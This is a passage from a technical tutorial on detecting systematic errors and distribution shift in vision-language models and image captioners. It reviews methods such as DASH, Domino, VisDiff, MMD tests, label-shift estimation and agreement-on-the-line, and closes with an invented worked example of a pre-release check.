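where q(C) is the generated picture. L_vlm is small when the VLM is likely to answer "Yes", and L_det is small when the detector finds no sign of the object. In one run for "pill bottle", the probability of "Yes" rose from 0.21 to 0.87 while the detector's confidence stayed at 0.00. With natural logarithms, the sum fell from 1.56 to 0.14.

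Without L_det, the optimiser could succeed by generating a picture of a pill bottle. With L_det, if the VLM answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.99 and the detector's confidence was 0.95, the sum would be about 3.0, far worse than 0.14.

The optimiser changes the generator's input because changing pixels directly tends to produce patterns that mislead a model but don't look like anything. The generated pictures are only used as queries, so the final clusters contain only pictures from the web.

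### Leopards in pictures of beads

Augustin and colleagues ran both variants for 380 kinds of object on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT with different language models. Adding up the results of all six searches, they found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 pictures, though the same picture can be counted more than once.

| Model | Clusters, DASH-LLM | Clusters, DASH-OPT | Pictures, DASH-LLM | Pictures, DASH-OPT |
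|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 | 99,300 | 221,700 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 3,632 | 4,632 | 162,400 | 252,000 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 2,001 | 3,229 | 78,500 | 133,800 |

DASH-LLM mostly found errors that follow from things often appearing together. PaliGemma reported cellos in pictures of sheet music, and ptarmigans (mountain birds) in pictures of mountainsides. DASH-OPT also found errors that few people would think to test. For "dam", DASH-LLM found four clusters of waterfalls and other water, while DASH-OPT found ten, including clusters of cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet.

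DASH-OPT found that PaliGemma reports leopards in pictures of beads. Its optimiser turned a description of cracks in a rock into a picture of beads, and PaliGemma then made the same error on real photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues point out that "leopard beads" exist, though the beads in these pictures don't have the pattern. Similarly, a LLaVA-NeXT model reported beehives in portraits of women, perhaps because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. These explanations are guesses, but they suggest that a model can learn a wrong association from a word's other uses as well as from objects that appear together.

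Rare objects had more of these errors than common ones in all three models. Augustin and colleagues measured how common an object was by counting its occurrences in OpenImages. LLaVA-NeXT was not trained on OpenImages, so the counts are only a rough guide to how common the object was in that model's training data.

Finding at least some of these errors required a large collection of pictures. PaliGemma reported a sausage in pictures of baobab trees and an apple in pictures of colourful wellington boots. The pictures most similar to these in COCO and in Objects365, which has 1.7 million training pictures, didn't cause the same errors.

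### Checking that the objects are absent

The detector may have missed some of the objects. To check, people looked at ten random pictures for each object from DASH-OPT's results for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of the pictures, and another 7.8% were unclear. In POPE, the object was present in 25.5% of the pictures where PaliGemma was counted as wrongly reporting it.

The detector's mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of object. For example, it didn't count trucks or vans as cars, and it missed plush mice. An entire cluster can therefore be false even though the average error is low, so a developer should look at some pictures from a cluster before acting on it. DASH can also miss errors that the detector and the VLM share, because the filter discards any picture where both make the same mistake.

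The wording of the question mattered little for the LLaVA-NeXT models, which answered "Yes" for about 80% of the pictures on average across 11 wordings. PaliGemma's rate fell to 31% for "Is [object] in the image?", a wording from its training, but stayed above 80% for several others. Training apparently made it less likely to answer "Yes" only for that form of the question.

Like POPE, DASH uses yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show whether a captioner would mention the leopard unprompted. A developer could test this by asking the captioner for open-ended descriptions of the pictures in each cluster and counting how many descriptions mention the object.

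### Other models and harder questions

Augustin and colleagues also tested how often the pictures caused the same error in models that were not used in the search. The average rate was 18% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% for Llama 3.2-VL. Size made little difference, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL had a rate of 19%. The image encoder mattered more. Of two models built on the same language model, the one with CLIP had a rate of 60% and the one with SigLIP 43%, though the SigLIP model also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (77% against 83%).

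These rates don't measure how many such errors each model makes overall, because the search targeted other models. A search aimed at Llama 3.2-VL might find clusters that don't affect PaliGemma.

For a new benchmark, DASH-B, the researchers chose pictures that had misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each of the 1,341 pictures, which cover 70 kinds of object. The benchmark also has about as many pictures with the objects present. The next table gives the percentage of questions about absent objects that four other models answered correctly.

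| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-2-3B | 97.3 | 40.9 |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9 | 44.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7 | 76.7 |

GPT-4o-mini's POPE score covers only the 77.5% of questions to which it gave a valid answer. All four models are now old. DASH-B's pictures are difficult by design, so its scores aren't error rates for ordinary photographs. The scores show that a model can score above 90% on POPE and still report many absent objects in other pictures.

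### Training on the pictures found

To test whether the clusters could help repair a model, Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on 200 pictures without each object and 400 with it. They kept one cluster per object out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, PaliGemma answered every question about these clusters wrongly, because the search had selected pictures that it got wrong. After fine-tuning, it answered 57.6% correctly.

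On DASH-B, the share of correct answers about absent objects rose from 26.4% to 45.9%. Overall accuracy rose to 68.0%, but the paper gives two figures for the original model, 56.4% and 62.0%, so the gain was either about 12 points or 6.

An earlier version of the fine-tuning improved results on the held-out clusters by 77.7 points, but reduced the share of objects present in Objects365 pictures that the model recognised from 69.0% to 56.6%. Its training pictures showed objects prominently, whereas objects in Objects365 are often small. Replacing some of the original training pictures with ones from the Objects365 training set raised recognition to 73.0%, but reduced the gain on absent objects.

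The final version did slightly worse on other tasks. POPE accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and the CIDEr score for COCO captions from 124.5 to 121.3. The captioning tests measured only CIDEr, so it's unknown whether the captions mentioned fewer absent objects.

### Grouping errors by what the pictures share

DASH starts from an object and looks for pictures that cause errors, whereas slice discovery starts from a set of pictures on which the model's errors are already known. A slice is a group of examples with something in common, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Some classifiers learned to look for the drain, which doctors use to treat collapsed lungs, so they often missed patients who didn't have one yet.

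Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for such groups in three steps. They convert each picture to CLIP-style features z, sort the pictures into groups, and find a phrase that describes each group. The sorting step fits a statistical model that makes this sum as large as possible across the pictures:

Σ_j P(S_j) × P(z | S_j) × [P(y | S_j) × P(ŷ | S_j)]^γ

Here S_j is a group, y is the correct label and ŷ is the classifier's answer. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on how the pictures look. A higher γ favours groups whose pictures also share a label and a kind of error. To name a group, Domino subtracts the average features of its most common class and picks the phrase closest to what remains. For a group of birds photographed at night, subtracting "bird" should leave something close to "night".

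Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew the weak group in advance. It found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. A search that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a model has no systematic errors. For groups caused by a spurious correlation, a baseline that sorted pictures only by their correct and predicted labels did better than Domino's sorting method. A developer who suspects that a captioner links sheep with grass could start by looking through the pictures where it wrongly wrote "sheep".

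Domino needs a correct label and a predicted label for every picture, which captions don't provide. A developer can get both by choosing one object at a time and recording whether the picture contains it and whether the caption mentions it. *Symbal* (2026) works on captions directly, searching a set of pictures with model-written captions for recurring errors.

Other successors change how the groups are formed. *HiBug2* (2025) searches combinations of named attributes, so every group has a description. It found about 500 weak groups for CLIP, and the classifiers in its experiments lost up to 64.6% in accuracy on groups it predicted would be difficult. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose possible causes of failure, uses VLMs to find matching examples, and then tests statistically whether errors are more common among them. *VISLIX* (2025) lets people inspect the groups and search for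 new ones they suspect. *GH-ESD* covers detecting and outlining objects, and *VISLIX* demonstrates its tool on a car detector, so neither provides evidence about captions.

### Describing how failures differ from successes

A developer can also put the failed pictures in one set and the successful ones in another, then ask what distinguishes them. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, automated this with a method called VisDiff:

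1. Take 20 random pictures from each set and caption them with BLIP-2.
2. Have GPT-4 read the captions and propose differences between the sets. Repeat with new samples.
3. Use CLIP to measure how well each proposed description fits every picture in both sets, and rank the descriptions by how well they separate the sets.
4. Discard descriptions for which a t-test finds no significant difference.

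On 50 pairs of sets with subtle differences, such as people practising yoga and people meditating, the top description was right 61% of the time, and one of the top five was right 80% of the time. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) builds on this work to describe large sets of pictures.

Using VisDiff to find a captioner's errors is a problem because VisDiff itself relies on a captioner. If BLIP-2 also writes "sheep" for empty fields, GPT-4 may conclude that the failed pictures contain sheep. Human captions for a sample of the pictures would avoid this.

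Dunlap and colleagues applied VisDiff to pictures that two ResNet classifiers had both got wrong. One of the top descriptions was "people interacting with objects". To check it, they used an object detector to separate pictures with people from those without. ResNet-50 classified 67.2% of the pictures with people correctly, compared with 70.0% of those without, and ResNet-101 classified 68.8% and 72.3% correctly. The difference supports the description, but it is small. Both models were right on most pictures with people, and most of their errors on these pictures would probably have happened even without people in them.

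### Different inputs that a model treats as the same

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, found errors without any labels. Their system, MultiMon, relies on the observation that if two descriptions with different meanings produce the same picture, the picture must be wrong for at least one of them.

MultiMon looks for pairs of sentences that CLIP's text encoder treats as nearly identical but a separate language model treats as different. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then reads 150 of these pairs, describes the patterns it finds, and writes new pairs that fit each pattern.

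The search found 14 patterns, including ignored negation and ignored quantities. Tong and colleagues gave new pairs to four image generators and judged the results without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% of pairs from a version that started with random sentences. When asked to name CLIP's weaknesses without seeing examples, GPT-4 named only two of the 14, so most of the patterns came from the search.

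These tests involved image generators, and the reasoning applies less well to captioners because two different photographs can both deserve the caption "a dog on a lawn". Matching captions indicate an error only if the caption is false for one picture or leaves out something important. A developer could look for pairs of pictures whose embeddings are nearly identical in CLIP but not in DINOv2, ask the captioner to describe each picture in detail, and check whether the descriptions include the differences.

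*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) searches for difficult questions instead. It uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write questions that a VLM is likely to get wrong, and another VLM checks the answers. The trained model found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. Like other automatic judges, the checking model may miss errors it would make itself.

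### Telling a real pattern from chance

All of these searches consider many groups, and some groups will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a captioner makes errors at random on 10% of pictures, and a developer examines 200 groups of 50 pictures each. The groups will average about five errors each, but about five of the 200 groups will have ten or more. Each of these would seem to have at least twice the usual error rate, and a language model could probably find a plausible description for it.

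A significance test helps only if it corrects for the number of groups tested. VisDiff's t-test uses a threshold of 0.05, so testing 200 descriptions that reflect no real difference would produce about ten false discoveries. Dunlap and colleagues report that VisDiff's accuracy dropped to near zero when they mixed two sets until they no longer differed. This is only partly reassuring, because accuracy here measures whether VisDiff named the original difference, not how many false descriptions it still produced.

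It is also hard to measure how often a search finds false patterns in practice. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that this requires a complete list of the model's real weak points, which is available for artificial test cases but rarely for real ones.

The best protection is to test the description on new pictures. If the developer in the example collects 200 new pictures for one of the suspicious groups, a 10% error rate would produce about 20 errors, and a 20% rate would produce about 40. Seeing 40 errors would be very unlikely if the true rate were 10%.

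The new pictures have to include everything that fits the description, whether or not the captioner gets it wrong. DASH's fourth step retrieves new pictures, which makes an isolated error unlikely to grow into a large cluster, but it keeps only the pictures that cause the error. A cluster of 50 pictures of beads could therefore come from 60 similar pictures or from 500. VisDiff's check of the pattern involving people used new groupings of pictures from ImageNet, the same dataset that had suggested the pattern. The check was more independent in a comparison of two versions of an image generator. VisDiff had found more vivid colours in the newer version's pictures, and Dunlap and colleagues confirmed higher colour saturation in pictures made from a separate set of prompts.

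People also need to agree on what they are testing. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports that people formed different explanations for the same group of pictures. Even when a description fitted most of the group, the model didn't necessarily do badly on other pictures that matched it. One person might describe a group as "beads" and another as "small round objects in bright colours". Only new pictures of beads, sweets and marbles could show which description predicts the errors.

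A captioner's developer should write down the description of the group and the expected error before collecting new pictures. A comparison set should be as similar as possible apart from the suspected cause. If the suspected error is a false mention of sheep, for example, the two sets could show empty green fields and empty ploughed fields. The captioner then describes both sets with the instruction it will have in use, and people who don't know which result the developer expects check the captions against the pictures.

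## Checking for distribution shift before deployment

Suppose a team has a trained captioner and a few thousand uncaptioned, unlabelled pictures from the place where people will use it. The team can find out whether these pictures differ from the training pictures. Predicting how much worse the captions will be is harder, because every method that works without labels depends on assumptions about what has changed, and researchers have mostly tested these methods on classifiers.

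### Testing whether the pictures differ

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets would be if both came from the same distribution. These tests work poorly on raw pixels, so the team would normally run each image through an encoder and compare the resulting features.

A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m training pictures with features x and n new pictures with features x′, an estimate of it is

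MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_(i≠j) k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_(i≠j) k(x′_i, x′_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j)

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

The function k measures the similarity between two pictures' features. It is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how fast it falls as the difference grows. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the averages are 0.60 within the training pictures, 0.70 within the new ones and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20. The result would be close to zero if both sets came from the same distribution.

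To find out whether an MMD of 0.20 is large, the team can use a permutation test. The test mixes the two sets, splits them again at random and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give 0.20 or more, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

The team can also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, as in Name That Dataset. With equal numbers from both sets, guessing would get 120 or more of 200 test pictures right only about 0.3% of the time, so a score of 120 is good evidence of a difference. The team needs to resize and compress both sets the same way first, because the classifier can otherwise use resolution alone to tell them apart.

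Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such methods on MNIST's digits and CIFAR-10's objects. They added noise to some or all of the test pictures, rotated and zoomed them, or removed pictures of one class, then counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% level. These are the percentages, averaged over all the changes:

| Method | 10 new pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
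|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each output of a classifier trained for the task | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the sets apart | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The best method overall used an ordinary classifier's class probabilities. A captioner has no fixed list of classes, but a team could ask it whether each of 50 objects is in the picture and use the probabilities of "yes" instead.

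Detection depended heavily on the type of change. With 100 pictures, the best method detected strong rotations, shifts and zooms 70% of the time, but detected the removal of pictures from one class only 7% of the time. Even with 10,000 pictures, it missed 30% of these removals. Label shift may therefore go unnoticed in a sample that would easily reveal a new camera. Changes that affected only a tenth of the pictures were also hard to find, and were detected 54% of the time with 1,000 pictures. A negative result from a few hundred pictures is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

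These tests also assume that the pictures are independent. Forty photographs of the same gate taken by one person carry little more information than one photograph, so including them all will make the tests overstate the evidence for a difference. Keeping one picture per person per day would reduce this problem.

### When a detected difference is harmless

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on views from 0° to 175° and then gave it views from 180° to 355°. Their tests for distribution shift clearly detected the change, but the classifier was no less accurate. The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, which were supposed to be equivalent, and this did not reduce accuracy either. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred.

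A captioner could easily be in the same position. If the new pictures come from a phone that makes colours slightly warmer, a test on enough pictures will detect the change, but the captioner will still caption a mug "a mug". A significance test measures the evidence that a difference exists, and this evidence grows with the number of pictures even when the difference is tiny.

To judge whether the change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the few new pictures that the domain classifier (the one trained to tell the sets apart) most confidently identifies as new. If the model does badly on these, the change is probably harmful. They needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than pictures in the sample. For a captioner, this could mean checking 50 captions against their pictures. The error rate on these 50 doesn't estimate the overall error rate in deployment, because the classifier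 picked the least familiar pictures.

### Estimating how often a subject appears

If only the frequencies of subjects have changed, the captioner's own output can reveal the new frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the idea with a pneumonia classifier that trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. This isn't the true rate, because the classifier makes errors, but the team knows from labelled training data how often it makes them. The method uses the equation

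q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y)

where q(ŷ) is the share of new pictures with each prediction, p(ŷ | y) is the confusion matrix, which records how often each true class leads to each prediction, and q(y) is the unknown share of each class. Inverting the matrix gives q(y).

With two classes, this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a captioner mentions sheep in 90% of the training pictures with sheep and 4% of those without. Sheep were in 5% of the training pictures. In the new place, 21.2% of captions mention them. If q is the true share of new pictures with sheep, then

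0.212 = 0.90 q + 0.04 (1 − q), so q = (0.212 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.20

Sheep are now four times as common as in the training data. The team can also predict that the captioner will miss sheep in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2.0% of the pictures and wrongly mention them in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2%, for a total error rate of 5.2%, up from 4.3% on the training distribution. The team can then use the new share of sheep pictures in the label shift correction that divides out the old prior, or retrain with more weight on pictures of sheep, as Lipton and colleagues do.

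Their method needs three conditions:

- Each class must look the same in both places, so that p(x | y) is unchanged.
- Every class that occurs in use must also occur in the training data.
- The confusion matrix must be invertible. If the captioner mentioned sheep in 30% of pictures whether or not they contained any, the mention rate would always be 30% and would reveal nothing.

The estimate is unreliable when the two rates are close. If they were 50% and 45%, the formula would divide by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the mention rate would become an error of 20 points in the estimate.

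For captioners, the first condition is the most likely to fail. Suppose sheep still appear in only 5% of the new pictures, but the new fields are greener and emptier, and the captioner now mentions sheep in 17.6% of the pictures without them. The mention rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.176, which is again 21.2%. Because the method would count hallucinated sheep as real ones, it would still estimate that 20% of the pictures contain sheep and predict an error rate of 5.2%, when the real error rate is about 17%.

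Lipton and colleagues describe a check that could expose this. The team weights each labelled training picture by q(y)/p(y), so that sheep have their estimated new share, and compares the features of the weighted training set with those of the new pictures. If only the shares have changed, the two sets of features should match to within sampling error. If they don't, the team should discard the estimate.

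The experiments in the 2018 paper used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with artificial changes in class frequency. Sorting captions into two classes by whether they mention sheep makes the arithmetic possible, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for generated text.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Another approach compares many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with higher accuracy on pictures like their training data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted ones. The relation was close to a straight line for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, and it held across model designs and training set sizes. In symbols,

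Φ⁻¹(accuracy in use) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line doesn't mean that accuracy stays the same. All the models might lose 20 points and still keep their order. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images.

Finding a and b this way requires labels from the place of use, which the team doesn't have. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated them without labels by measuring how often pairs of models gave the same answer. Where accuracies fell on a line, agreement rates fell on a line with almost the same slope and intercept.

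Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of in-distribution pictures and 75% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 59%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 1.02 and an intercept of about −0.63. A model with 85% accuracy on in-distribution pictures should have about 66% on the new ones. A real estimate would use many more pairs.

The method works only if the models make different mistakes, and models fine-tuned from the same base may not. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested models that differed in the order of their training data, the subset of data used, or the random starting values of the final layer. Only different starting values reliably gave agreement rates that matched the accuracy line. On distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, the estimates from these models were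 off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy. The other two kinds of variation produced models that agreed too often on the new pictures, which raised the average error to 36–37%.

The estimate may be unreliable when agreement between models on the original data fits poorly with their agreement on the deployment data. For ImageNet images with a glass-like blur, the fit was below the paper's cut-off and the estimates were off by more than 70%, compared with 16% for a method based on the models' confidence. The agreement-based approach also failed when Saxena and colleagues compared checkpoints of a language model without fine-tuning them.

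In-distribution accuracy can even be misleading. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual relation, so that the models with the best in-distribution accuracy do worst on other data. Spurious features, such as grass as a sign of sheep, can have the same effect. The proof concerns linear classifiers, so it doesn't establish how often this happens with captioning models. But captions scraped from the web are noisy and full of such features, which is a reason not to assume that a model with better in-distribution accuracy will also do better on other data.

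Saxena and colleagues tested generated answers to questions and found that agreement still matched accuracy, but they left long-form generation for later work. Captions are also hard to compare because "a dog on a lawn" and "a terrier playing outside" differ in wording but can both be right. A team could instead measure whether two captioners mention the same objects. But if both learned to associate empty fields with sheep, they will agree on false captions, and the estimate of their accuracy will be too high.

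### Ranking models by the cues they rely on

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measure this kind of dependence directly. Their method, SRA, helps a team choose among VLMs for a particular place without running any of them on pictures from that place. It predicts each model's error as

predicted error = source error + Σ_j R_j × d_j

Source error is the model's error rate on 200 labelled questions about familiar pictures. A cue j is something that can suggest a wrong answer, such as the surroundings of an absent object. The model's reliance on the cue, R_j, is the extra error the model makes when the cue misleads. The share of questions in the new place on which the cue misleads is d_j.

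One way to measure a model's reliance on surroundings is to erase an object from each of 100 pictures, leaving the things that usually appear with it, and ask the model whether the object is there. As a control, the model is also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Subtracting the control's rate of yes answers from the rate for erased objects should cancel out errors caused by the editing. If a model answers yes for 45% of the erased objects and 5% of the unrelated ones, its reliance is 0.40.

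Suppose that model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 0.40, while model B has 9% and 0.10. If the surroundings mislead on 5% of questions, A has the lower predicted error, at 7% against 9.5%. If they mislead on half of the questions, B has the much lower error, at 14% against 25%. The predicted errors are equal when the surroundings mislead on about 13% of questions, so no single leaderboard could rank the two models correctly for both settings.

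To estimate d, the method uses a separate detector to flag questions about an object that seems to be missing from a scene where it would be expected. It then corrects for the detector's known errors with the same kind of formula as in the sheep example. Measuring those errors still required 650 to 1,200 labelled questions per collection.

Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions before testing the method on new pictures where about 80% of the questions were misleading. The table gives the error rates of the models that three selection methods chose:

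| Pictures | Lowest source error | SRA | Lowest error on 400 labelled questions from the test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 6.6% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| OpenImages | 31.5% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| Objects365 | 29.3% | 17.6% | 17.5% |

SRA cut the error from 30.4% to 18.8% on OpenImages and Objects365 combined. Contrary to the prediction, it made no clear difference on COCO, probably because nearly all the models could already answer the misleading questions there.

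The last column matters most to a team deploying a model in only one place. Labelling 400 questions from that place led to a choice at least as good as SRA's, with fewer labels than SRA's detector needed. SRA is more useful for choosing among many models for many places, since one labelled set can serve them all. On OpenImages and Objects365, picking the model with the fewest false "yes" answers in POPE's adversarial setting also did as well as SRA, although that rule did worse over a wider range of test sets.

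The same experiments suggest that a model's confidence is an unreliable guide. When a sentence pasted onto a picture falsely said that a visible object was absent, the models it misled still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures. Selecting models by confidence sometimes meant choosing one that was 40 points or more worse than the best model.

Most of the tests used yes-or-no questions. In one exception, Mohammad and Younis asked 40 models to name an object in one or two words while a sticker in the photograph named something else. Reliance measured with the same kind of question predicted which models the stickers would mislead (rank correlation 0.74). Reliance measured with yes-or-no questions about COCO pictures was almost unrelated to reliance in free answers (−0.02). A team choosing a captioner should therefore measure reliance in the captions themselves,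 for example by erasing the sheep from a picture and checking whether the new caption still mentions them, though the paper reports no test of the method on full captions.

### Comparing themes before and after training

A team that has fine-tuned a captioner can also check for over-attribution, which is when the model describes unrelated pictures in terms of a theme from training. The team needs a fixed control set of varied pictures that don't show the theme, such as kitchens, streets, animals and documents, so that any caption mentioning it is an error. The team then captions every picture with the model from before and after fine-tuning, using the same instruction and settings, and compares how many captions mention the theme.

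The set has to be large enough. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the usual formula for the number of pictures per model is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 1% and 5%, the result is about 284 pictures. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

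The formula assumes that each model captions different pictures. When both caption the same pictures, the team can use a more sensitive test that counts only the pictures where the two models differ. Suppose the theme appears in 3 of 300 captions before training and 15 afterwards, including the original 3. Then 12 pictures gained the theme and none lost it. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

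Finding no mentions in 300 captions would not rule out the error. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of 300 clean captions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but only for pictures like those in the control set. They can use a cluster search to look for the error in other kinds of picture.

Checking many themes requires a correction for multiple comparisons, as a cluster search does. The simplest divides the 5% significance level by the number of themes, so 20 themes get 0.25% each. Telling a 1% rate from a 5% rate then takes about 540 pictures per model. People should also read a sample of the captions that the word list didn't match, in case the list lacks synonyms such as "ewes" or "a flock".

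### A worked check

The following example shows how a team might combine these methods. The captioner, numbers and limits are invented, and the procedure is not an established standard.

A team has fine-tuned a VLM on photographs from farms. A walking charity wants to use the model to describe photographs of footpaths to blind walkers, some of whom have guide dogs and avoid livestock. The team has 4,000 unlabelled footpath photographs, no more than one per walker per day, and sets half of them aside for the final check. Before looking at any results, the team decides that the model may mention livestock that isn't there in at most 1% of photographs.

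1. **Compare the pictures.** The team trains a classifier to tell farm photographs from footpath photographs, after resizing both in the same way. It will stop if the most typical footpath pictures show subjects that the training captions never mention. The classifier is right on 820 of 1,000 test pictures, so the sets clearly differ. The most typical footpath pictures show gates, stiles and empty fields, all of which occur in the training captions, so the team continues.
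2. **Read the captions of the least familiar pictures.** Two people check captions for the 50 pictures that the classifier most confidently identified as footpaths. The team will stop if three or more captions invent livestock. Seven do, all in empty fields. The team adds 3,000 correctly captioned photographs of empty fields to the training data, fine-tunes the model again and returns to the first step with footpath pictures it hasn't used. This time one caption in 50 invents livestock, so it goes on.
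3. **Estimate the error rate without labels.** On labelled farm pictures, the new version mentions livestock in 90.5% of those with animals and 0.5% of those without. It mentions livestock in 9.5% of footpath pictures, which gives an estimated true share of 10% and a predicted rate of invented livestock of 0.45%. The team will stop if this rate is above 1%, and will discard the estimate if the weighted farm pictures still differ from the footpath pictures. They do differ, because farms have fewer stiles. The team discards the reassuring 0.45% and continues without it.
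4. **Compare themes before and after training.** Both versions describe 300 varied pictures without livestock. The team will stop if mentions of livestock have risen significantly. They rise from one to two, which could easily be chance. Two mentions in 300 are still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, so this result can't justify release by itself.
5. **Check a random sample from the place of use.** People compare 300 captions with their pictures, drawn at random from the photographs set aside. The team will release the captioner only if none of them invents livestock, which would put the rate below about 1%. One caption does. The upper limit is now about 1.6%, so the team doesn't release it.

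If the team keeps checking another 50 pictures until the upper limit falls below 1%, a bad captioner gets extra chances to pass. The team should instead choose a new sample size and a new rule in advance, and use pictures that nobody has checked.

A larger sample would also make a good captioner less likely to fail. If the true rate is 0.3%, well within the limit, the captioner still has a 59% chance of making at least one such error in 300 pictures and failing. With 1,000 pictures, the team could allow up to four errors and still put the upper limit just below 1%. The same captioner would then pass about 82% of the time.
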